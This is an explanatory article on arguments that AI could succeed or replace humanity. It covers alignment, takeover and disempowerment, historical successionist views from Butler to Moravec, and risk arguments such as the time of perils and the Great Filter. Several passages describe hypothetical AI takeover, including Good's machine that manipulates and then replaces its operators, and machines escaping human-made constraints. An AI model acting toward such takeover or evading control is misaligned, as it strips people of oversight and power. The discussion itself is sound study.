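# Is humanity on course to be replaced by machines? The arguments about extinction and succession, and the positions people take

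## What would it mean for machines to succeed humanity?

Machine succession is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) will take humanity's place and run and shape civilisation, whether or not any people are left. The plainest version is that technology is on course to end human civilisation, or the human species itself, and that machines will carry on afterwards. Some people who believe this are trying to prevent it, and some look forward to it. Many others think nothing like this will happen.

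The claim that machines will succeed humanity raises three questions: whether it will happen, whether it would be bad, and whether people can influence the outcome. Whether it will happen is a forecasting question, which evidence about computers, economies and institutions can inform. Whether it would be bad is an ethical question, which no measurement of a computer's abilities can answer. Whether people can influence the outcome depends on engineering and politics. These questions are easily confused. An argument that machines are bound to replace people can sound like an argument for letting them, but the second doesn't follow from the first, just as expecting to die doesn't make medicine a mistake.

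The claim that humanity is "on course" to be replaced by machines is about what will happen if development continues as it is now. Someone might put the odds of catastrophe at nine in ten on the present course but at one in ten overall, because they expect governments to change that course. If the two numbers were quoted without saying which one assumes the present course, they would look like the opinions of two different people.

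### Superintelligence, self-improvement and alignment

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, whereas artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly matches people across most mental tasks. A chess program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and a superintelligent system would have a similar advantage in law, engineering, salesmanship and military planning. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. That is harder than beating any one expert, since a company or a ministry can do things that none of its employees could do alone. Superintelligence doesn't imply omnipotence, and Genewein and colleagues warn against assuming that it could cure ageing or restore the climate.

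In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same, much as a toolmaker can use a lathe to make a more accurate lathe, but without the toolmaker. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the full version as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic adds that no one has reached that point and that it may never come. The term is often used for milder processes. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) separates the open-ended loop from bounded self-refinement, as when a chatbot criticises and rewrites its own draft, which improves the draft but not the chatbot.

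The loop matters in these arguments because it can make growth faster than exponential. Under exponential growth, a quantity doubles at a steady pace, say once a year. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, each doubling can take less time than the last. Suppose the first takes a year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The times never add up to more than two years, so on paper the quantity passes every finite limit by then. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and they call the point where the curve goes to infinity a singularity. Genewein and colleagues treat such growth as a theoretical possibility, but note that frictions in finite systems usually flatten the curve long before the singularity, and that nobody knows where those frictions begin for automated AI research.

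Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. If a lorry driver asks a satnav for the shortest route and gets stuck in a farm lane, that is a small case of misalignment, because the satnav did what the driver asked but not what the driver wanted. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a system could do catastrophic harm without being conscious or hostile, for instance because its designers specified its objective badly. The definition of alignment also leaves open whose intentions count, so an AI perfectly aligned with one general might be very bad for everyone else. A takeover is when AI systems seize power against the will of the people who built or run them. Succession could also happen without a takeover, if people handed over power gradually or on purpose.

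### Where things could end up

Five endpoints come up again and again, and they differ in who is left and who is in charge.

| Endpoint | Does *Homo sapiens* survive? | Who runs civilisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Final extinction | No | Nobody |
| Terminal extinction with machine heirs | No | Machines |
| Disempowerment | Yes | Usually machines; possibly a few people, or nobody |
| Human–machine merger | Perhaps, beside altered descendants | People who have become partly or wholly machine |
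| Coexistence under human direction | Yes | People |

The distinction between terminal and final extinction comes from the philosopher Émile Torres. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) defines terminal extinction as the species disappearing for good, and final extinction as the species disappearing for good without leaving successors. An AI that killed everyone would therefore cause terminal but not final extinction, because the AI would still exist. Torres illustrates this with the stock example of a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which uses human bodies as raw material. It is debatable whether this counts as succession, because the system would be an heir of a sort, but it is a stretch to say that it would run a civilisation. Torres also defines normative extinction, in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such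 as consciousness.

This matters because people mean different things by "humanity". Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, points out that many futurists count humanity's successors as part of humanity, even wholly non-biological ones, sometimes on the condition that they have a moral status like that of people. By that definition, our whole species could die out without human extinction having happened. Two people could therefore sign the same petition against extinction even though only one of them cares whether the species survives.

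Disempowerment means that people survive but permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that it might accompany material prosperity and need not begin with a disaster. People who hand decisions to machines still have influence if they can overrule a system or vote to replace it, and the loss becomes permanent only when no realistic way back remains. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. This would happen if automated systems tangled the world's supply chains beyond anyone's power to repair. So disempowerment can happen without succession, although the two usually appear together in the scenarios that worry people.

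In a merger, people would alter themselves through gene editing, brain-computer implants, or copying their minds into software, until their descendants no longer belonged to *Homo sapiens*. Unaltered people might live on beside them. If the unaltered people gradually died out instead, possibly without violence, that would also be terminal extinction. In *Tech Capitalists Don't Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres (2025) accuses leading figures in technology of seeing replacement by digital "post-humans" as progress.

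Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants governments to commit to an endpoint in which humans and machines coexist under human direction. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asks for a world in which AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The machines in such a world might be far cleverer than the people directing them, but this would differ from disempowerment because people could still overrule the machines.

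Extinction and succession can each happen without the other. AI might help a terrorist group release a pandemic that killed everyone. Today's data centres depend on people for electricity, spare parts and repairs, so the machines would presumably stop soon afterwards, and nothing would take humanity's place. Or people might live on for thousands of years under machine rule, well fed but with no say in important decisions. Evidence that machines are gaining power is therefore not yet evidence that people will die out. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that extinction needs a separate argument, which has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail for people scattered across the globe in very different circumstances. They also describe an irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity for a viable civilisation. AI could contribute to that too,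 without causing extinction or succession.

### Which endpoints count as bad

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been. The term therefore involves a judgement about which futures are worth having. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom as writing that permanently ruling out transformative change to human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a world of contented, unaltered people and obedient machines could be an existential catastrophe, while a world of flourishing machines and no people might not be.

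Part of the disagreement is about whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people who exist or will exist anyway. On an impersonal view, the value of lives that might never begin also counts. Torres asks readers to imagine two people who agree that it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. One objects only to the suffering and early deaths of some eight billion people. The other thinks the worst part is that a vast number of later people will never be born. Torres calls the process of dying out Going Extinct and the resulting state Being Extinct. Successionism, the view that succession by machines would be good or acceptable even if humans die out, is easier to defend on the impersonal view, because good machine lives could be weighed against the missing human ones.

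### Doomers and accelerationists

Press coverage tends to sort the people in this debate into "doomers" and "accelerationists". Doomers, or more neutrally pessimists, expect AI development on its present course to end in extinction or disempowerment. Accelerationists hold that AI, or technology in general, should be developed faster. One person can hold both positions, because the first is a forecast and the second is a view about policy.

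The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted the end of the human race and welcomed it, or came close to welcoming it. In a self-description quoted by Torres, he "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and then offers ideas for hastening the change. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes an extinction doctrine whose adherents make a similar forecast but regard it as a catastrophe. They expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then, probably, to die out or lose power for good. People just as often share a concern for human survival but disagree about the forecast. Adherents of what the paper calls the replacement doctrine may care as much about human survival as the extinction doctrine's adherents do, but they expect AI to take over much of the work people do while civilisation carries on in recognisable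 form.

People who agree that superintelligence is close can still disagree about whether its builders could control it. Amadori and colleagues describe a dominance doctrine, the view that whoever builds superintelligence first will be able to overpower every rival. That view depends on the builders being able to control the system, which proponents of the extinction doctrine deny.

Some of the people who warn that AI could cause extinction are also building it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind both signed a public statement in May 2023 that called for making it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) complains that some of those who warn of extinction are among the industry's biggest champions. Hypocrisy could explain this, but Torres thinks many of the signatories sincerely believe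 that advanced AI is both very dangerous and the only way to reach a very good future.

### Why governments have joined the argument

By late 2026 AI systems were solving problems that had defeated human experts. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time under an outside force. They also list faster methods for multiplying matrices, a basic operation in computing, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, with draft repairs. Systems also work alone for much longer than they used to. Anthropic reports that its models could do software tasks that take a person four minutes in March 2024, and tasks that take a person twelve hours two years later. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its own codebase,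 though people still made most of the decisions about what to work on. The computing cost of a fixed task is also falling. If it drops fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years.

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for testing advanced AI, wrote to Burnham about the risks. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's statement that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. The next day Burnham told a committee of MPs that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, and promised to make control of AI the main goal of Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at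 an AI tipping point* (2026), Donald Trump, the American president, has instead made winning the AI race against China a top priority, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

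## Where did the idea of machine successors come from?

The prediction that machines will take over from people is older than the computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer living in New Zealand, made it in 1863, four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of early ideas about machines and evolution, Butler got Darwin's book soon after reaching the colony. In late 1862 he published an anonymous dialogue for and against Darwin's theory in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In June 1863 he applied the theory to machinery.

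### Butler's machines

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Butler wrote that machinery had advanced from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, while animals and plants had barely changed in the same time. He argued that human use does for machines what natural selection does for living things, because people keep and copy the useful ones and drop the rest. Watches, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. Engineers were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, which Butler thought would serve machines as intellect has served people. He concluded that people would eventually become the inferior race.

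Butler expected man to become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and he thought people might not mind. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, make new ones. This need is also the weak point of the forecast, as Butler half admits, because machines that can't reproduce without people depend on them completely, and he could hardly imagine machines breeding for themselves. But he thought people were becoming dependent too, since every day more of them spent their lives tending machines. Butler ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. He writes that if anyone objects that this is impossible, the objection only proves that the servitude has begun.

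It's hard to know how much of this Butler meant. In the letter, he looks forward to "a fertile union between two steam engines" and assures readers that farm animals have gained far more happiness than they have lost from people's taste for meat. He reworked the material for *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about an imaginary country, as a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*. Its fictional writer adds that machines could become conscious even if they have little or no consciousness now. He argues that anyone who had seen the Earth when it was a hot ball with a cooling crust would have sworn that nothing conscious could come of it, and yet something did. He fears the speed at which machines are changing, rather than any existing machine, and wants people to destroy the most advanced ones while they still can.

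Some reviewers thought these chapters were meant to make Darwin look absurd. In a preface to *Erewhon*, Butler denied this and professed the deepest admiration for Darwin. He called the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and said they were aimed at a different book, which he declined to name. If that is right, the first well-known argument for machine succession was a parody of bad reasoning. But Butler also admitted that he had expected readers to miss his intention and had chosen not to explain it. Later readers have sometimes ignored the parody. Muehlhauser (2012) begins *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, with the letter and treats its call to destroy the machines as sincere.

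Whether or not it was meant as a joke, the analogy can't explain why machines would rule people. Selection for usefulness to people can explain why machines improve, but breeders turned wolves into dogs through the same kind of selection, and dogs did not come to rule people.

### Good's intelligence explosion

Computers suggested a way that machines might reproduce. Muehlhauser quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in the late 1940s that simple automata can only build automata simpler than themselves, but that automata above a certain level of complexity could build better ones. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, wrote that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

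I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the war, turned this idea into a step-by-step argument. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Anyone who managed that could probably build one with a baby's intelligence at many times the expense, and one with the baby Newton's for a little more money. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, but he doubted that it did.

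The version of this idea that people still cite comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could start a loop of recursive self-improvement, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

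Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink too fast. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but the total gain never gets much beyond 20 per cent. His argument shows how an explosion could happen, but whether it would happen depends on how hard each further improvement is to find, and no definition can settle that.

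Good always thought that the outcome could go either way. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the explosion might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In it he also writes that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote the paper usually leave out both the opening claim and this condition. By 1970 Good doubted that anyone could rely on switching the machine off. In a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, the machine recommends its own operators,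 sees that they are well paid, and later replaces them with robots.

In 1998, when Good was eighty-two, the IEEE Computer Society, a professional body, gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote it in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat later got a copy from Good's former assistant. In it, Good quotes his old sentence about human survival and says he now suspects that "survival" should be "extinction". He thinks international competition means that people can't stop the machines from taking over, and writes that "we are lemmings".

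A few playful lines are limited evidence, but they do show that Good still expected machines to overtake people and no longer expected people to stay in control. The only reason he gave for this change was rivalry between countries, and people still dispute how strong a reason that is.

### Moravec's children

Hans Moravec, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who thought the human race had about a century left, based his argument on evolution. *Mind Children* (1988) starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. Culture is information stored outside the genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers, and it changes much faster than genes do, especially since the invention of printing. So far it has needed human bodies to sustain it, but machines do more of that work every year. Human DNA "will find itself out of a job", Moravec writes, once machines can maintain, reproduce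 and improve themselves, because culture can then pass from one generation of machines to the next without any people.

Unlike Butler, who treats machines as a rival kingdom, Moravec treats them as heirs, because they carry on something that people began. He still describes the human race as "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) expected robots to reach human level between 2030 and 2040, after generations with the brainpower of a reptile, a mammal and a primate. He based these dates on a comparison of the human retina with computer vision programs, from which he estimated that matching a retina would take about a billion computations a second. Scaling up to the whole brain, he estimated that matching it would take the power of roughly a million personal computers of the time. Machine calculation had been improving about a thousandfold every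 twenty years, so a single personal computer would need about forty years to improve a millionfold.

The arithmetic concerns hardware, and Moravec assumed that the software would keep pace. He was too optimistic about robots. He expected general-purpose machines that could clean a house or tune a car to arrive between 2000 and 2010, but they did not.

He called what would follow the "long, comfortable retirement" of the original human race. Robots would do all the essential work, governments would tax the robot companies, and the pension age would fall until people received pensions from birth. Only humans would ever have the vote. Engineers would build company law into the robots' motives so that they would not want to cheat, and law-abiding companies would band together against any that broke the law. People who wanted to become machines could do so if they gave up their legal standing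 as humans and left the Earth.

Moravec's safeguards would give people a pleasant retirement, but he didn't expect it to last. Companies would put research divisions in space, and he expected the built-in laws to stop constraining machines that redesigned themselves far from human voters. In a 1995 interview with the science writer Charles Platt, he imagined a company going out of business and leaving its space division running, and he called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Platt's *Superhumanism* reports that Moravec thought these machines would outgrow the ones on Earth, expand and eventually want the planet. He didn't expect humanity to last long after that, though he believed the takeover would be "swift and painless".

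When Platt described this as humanity's demise, Moravec replied, "I don't consider it a demise." He said the robots would continue humanity, and would no more make it extinct than children make their parents' generation extinct. Successionists still use this comparison. Moravec's original version rested partly on his expectation that the machines would keep many human priorities and values because they would develop from human programming. He also thought they might one day recreate their human ancestors in simulation. When Platt asked about people who didn't want any of this, Moravec said they would get used to it.

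Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, reached a similar conclusion by starting from medicine. In *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, Minsky (1994) observes that surgeons already replace worn-out body parts and argues that they will eventually be able to replace the brain too. They would only need to copy enough of what each part does to preserve its effects on the others. This would let people escape the brain's limits. Minsky cites a review of memory experiments in which people retained no more than about two bits of information a second. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day would retain about three billion bits in a hundred years, less than a compact disc holds. An artificial mind might also think a million times faster, so that half a minute would seem like a year.

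Minsky saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them", because people would be turning themselves into machines. Robots would inherit the Earth, he wrote, "but they will be our children". He used "children" both for people who replace their brains piece by piece and for minds that engineers build from scratch. The people may live to see the new world themselves, but a mind built from scratch is somebody else, so creating it doesn't keep any existing person alive.

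### Joy and de Garis

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, read the same forecasts and was horrified. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) traces his alarm to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to become robots or merge with them. In Kurzweil's next book, Joy read a passage about people letting machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually society depends on the machines so much that switching them off would amount to suicide, even though nobody has seized power or handed it over. Joy then learned that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning.

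Joy then found support for it in Moravec's later book *Robot*. Moravec recalls that when a land bridge joined North and South America, northern mammals wiped out nearly all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years. He writes that robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. Moravec thought taxes could hold this off, perhaps for a long while. Joy called the scenario "a textbook dystopia".

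Joy also added his own warning that robots, engineered organisms or microscopic machines able to copy themselves might multiply and get out of control, whereas a bomb goes off only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he feared that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies, which would put them within reach of small groups. When he took his worries to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

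In a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither happened. The comparison counts against Moravec's confidence as much as against Joy's fear, though it doesn't show that Joy was wrong.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicts in *The Artilect War* (2008) that "species dominance" will become the main issue in world politics later this century, as people argue over whether to build "artilects", artificial intellects with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* he calls those in favour Cosmists, for whom creating the next dominant species is close to a religion, and those against Terrans, who fear that the artilects might one day treat humanity as a pest. He expects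 a war between the two camps to kill billions of people, which could happen without any machine turning on humanity. He had been describing these camps since at least 1997, when Finney (1997), in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, noted how much his predicted future resembled Moravec's, with the machine-builders leaving for space and their opponents keeping the Earth.

Cosmists and Terrans agree about what the machines would be able to do, and Moravec and Joy largely agreed about it too. In a passage of *Mind Children* that Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec writes that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", but that people have very little choice, because sooner or later a virus, an asteroid or the expanding sun will destroy any culture that hasn't grown strong enough to cope. He told Platt that his projection was at least 50 per cent probable. Joy could have accepted that figure and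 been no less worried, because he wanted the people to survive, whereas for Moravec it was enough that the culture did. In 1970, Good imagined machines carrying on after humanity had died out, possibly with none of them conscious. He rated even this "zombie world" above a society in which most people live in misery, because zero is better than a negative number.

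## Does technological progress in general tend to end civilisations?

Moravec's warning that something will sooner or later destroy any culture that stays weak relies on the way small risks add up. If a civilisation has a constant chance r of ending each year, its chance of surviving n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 0.1 per cent, the civilisation will almost certainly survive the next year, but it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving the next thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving ten thousand. Much smaller risks have the same effect over longer periods. *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, an essay on the ethics of preventing extinction, gives the example of a 0.001 per cent risk every thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045 per cent chance of surviving a billion years.

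The arithmetic is right, but the constant risk is an assumption. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent this century and halves every century after that. It never reaches zero, yet the chance of surviving forever is about 81 per cent. So the argument only works if the risk doesn't fall, or falls too slowly.

A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent can't be the natural rate for our species either. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 300,000 years old, and at that rate it would have had practically no chance of lasting so long. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, so our record may make the natural risk look slightly lower than it was. If the risk is anywhere near 0.1 per cent today, people have raised it, presumably through technology.

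### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. A single black ball is enough, because people can't un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks nobody has drawn one so far, and puts this down to luck rather than care.

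Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and a bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which a bomb needs only glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could close the physics departments, but students would work out the secret, and scientists abroad would discover it independently. It could confiscate glass, but fragments would lie around for decades. Sooner or later, anyone who wanted to destroy a city would be able to.

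Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems when vital security interests are at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

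Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, civilisation isn't necessarily doomed, since much stronger policing and global governance might prevent the disaster. Some readers have taken him to be calling for mass surveillance. One commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of the hypothesis, replies that he calls such surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions.

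He also sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but mostly leaves it aside, so anyone who cites the paper to argue that technological progress leads to extinction needs further support for that claim.

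The urn is misleading in one respect, because it treats each invention as a separate gamble when some inventions make others less dangerous, as vaccines do for engineered viruses. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when someone invents a defence. Humanity's survival of every invention so far is also some evidence that black balls are rare, though not strong evidence if later inventions are more powerful than earlier ones. Most black balls would leave no successors, so the hypothesis supports succession only if the black ball is itself a machine that can carry on without people. Whether superintelligence would be such a black ball is a separate question.

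### The time of perils

Many people who think the risk is currently high expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but haven't yet learned to limit its use, and that those that survive it are fairly safe afterwards. If Sagan was right, a very long future depends on the next few centuries.

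In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad calculates how much depends on whether the perils end. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. People enjoy this century's value only if they survive it, which has probability 1 − r, and the next century's with probability (1 − r)². Summed over all future centuries, the expected value is v(1 − r)/r. The whole future is therefore worth only four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent a century, but 999 if it is 0.1 per cent.

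If someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. The expected gain is the product of the two, fv, which does not depend on r. For example, cutting the risk by a tenth gains a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20 per cent or 2 per cent. At 20 per cent, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries, and at 2 per cent it adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth fifty.

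If people can reduce this century's extinction risk by only a fixed number of percentage points, prevention is less valuable when the risk is high. Reducing it from 20 per cent to 19 is worth a twentieth of a century, whereas reducing it from 2 per cent to 1 is worth half a century. This is a problem for the usual case for preventing extinction, which combines a high risk with a vast future. If the risk stays high, the future won't be vast, because people who escape disaster this century will probably meet another one within a few more.

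Assuming that later centuries will be better than this one strengthens the case for reducing risk less than one might expect. In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, Thorstad lets the value of a century grow steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 50 centuries like ours if the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, but only half a century if it is 20 per cent. In the basic model with 20 per cent risk, even removing a tenth of the risk from every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century.

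A short time of perils followed by very low risk would restore the usual case for reducing risk. The table gives the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, assuming the risk is 20 per cent a century until the perils end.

| Risk per century after the perils | Perils last 2 centuries | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
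| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

In the working paper, Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false", but in the later version he claims only that it lacks good support. If technology makes the present dangerous, one might expect the risk to rise as technology becomes more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would reduce the risk by the enormous factor that the argument requires.

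Thorstad takes more seriously an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, in which richer societies spend more on safety because they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose. But he objects that the danger in this model comes from consumption, while most pessimists blame technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect them towards it. And each country has an incentive to let others pay for safety.

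Critics reply that the hypothesis doesn't have to be probable to matter. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the perils last two centuries and that the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent. That possibility alone adds 1.6 centuries to the value of removing a tenth of the present risk, sixteen times as much as the basic model gives. The expected-value reasoning seems right, but it won't persuade people who distrust small chances of huge benefits. Thorstad's result concerns how much prevention is worth, not how likely extinction is. Even the basic model's figure, a tenth of a century of human life, is a lot, especially to the people alive during it.

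Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI might end the perils by putting civilisation under a single controller able to manage every other risk. But if that controller were a machine that people couldn't overrule, they would have escaped extinction by accepting disempowerment.

### The doomsday argument

Another argument that humanity will end doesn't depend on any particular danger. By a common demographic estimate, about 117 billion people have been born so far. If a person alive today is equally likely to be anywhere in the birth order of everyone who will ever live, there is a 95 per cent chance that this person isn't in the first 5 per cent. In that case 117 billion is more than 5 per cent of the total, so the total is below about 2.3 trillion. At today's rate of roughly 130 million births a year, humanity would reach that limit in about 17,000 years.

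An essay published by Edge, an online magazine of science and ideas, defends this reasoning as ordinary scientific method. Physicists reject a theory when it makes their observations extremely improbable, and in doing so they bet that they aren't very unusual observers. People ten thousand years ago would have reached the wrong conclusion by the same method, as the essay acknowledges. But if everyone who ever lives bets on not being in the first 0.1 per cent, 99.9 per cent of them win.

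That is a good defence of the bet as a policy for everybody, but it is less helpful to people who want to know whether they are among the early ones who lose. They also know more than their place on the list. If they found strong evidence that civilisation would last for a billion years, they should change their estimate even by the essay's own reasoning, and they ought to consider evidence about weapons, diseases and machines as well.

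A more technical objection is that a person's existence is itself evidence that many people will exist, a rule philosophers call the self-indication assumption. Suppose two possible worlds are equally likely at the outset, one with 200 billion people in total and one with 200 trillion. Everyone in the small world is among the first 200 billion people, compared with one in a thousand in the large world. But the large world has a thousand times as many chances for any given person to exist at all. If that counts in its favour, the two factors cancel, and a person's birth order doesn't help predict how many people will ever live. Oddly, anyone who accepts the assumption also has a reason to believe in enormous populations before looking at any other evidence.

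The doomsday argument's implications for machine succession depend heavily on who belongs on the list. The Edge essay includes all intelligent beings, human or artificial, and concludes that a very long-lived or very large machine civilisation is as unlikely as a very long human future, because either would make us some of the first intelligent beings on Earth. If the list includes only humans, the argument suggests that people will die out fairly soon, but machines could still flourish for billions of years afterwards. If it includes all conscious beings, we must settle whether machines are conscious before applying the argument to them. The essay says that the list should follow general criteria that we meet, but we meet all three of these, and the doomsday argument gives no way of choosing between them.

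### The silent sky

If technological civilisations usually lasted, some of them should have spread across the galaxy by now. In the 1970s and early 1980s, the physicists Michael Hart and Frank Tipler argued that alien civilisations would have had plenty of time to build self-replicating probes and reach the Earth, and concluded that none exist (Williams, 2026, *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life*).

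Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues more generally that something must make it extremely unlikely that any given lump of dead matter will turn into life that expands and lasts. This Great Filter might be the origin of life, or another step our ancestors have already taken, in which case humanity may have a bright future. Or it might be something that stops civilisations at about our stage. The title claim of Hanson (2021), *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news*, follows from this argument, because the ruins of a small alien civilisation, for instance, would suggest that getting as far as we have is easy and that the hard part is still to come.

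AI seems an obvious candidate for a filter ahead of us, but a machine that replaces its makers is still there afterwards. The Conversation's *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, whose author also wrote an academic paper on the idea, says that superintelligence could be a bottleneck that few civilisations survive. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* quotes Hanson's remark that the disaster can't be an unfriendly super-AI "because that should be visible". A machine that turned its makers' planet into factories would have much the same reasons to go on to other stars, and it would count as expanding, lasting life. AI could still be the filter if it destroyed its makers and then broke down or stayed small, but the silence would then be evidence of final extinction, not succession.

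In *Don't fear the Filter*, Alexander (2014) finds it hard to believe that unfriendly AI would stop almost every advanced civilisation, as a filter must. A few careful or lucky survivors would be enough to make the sky visibly inhabited.

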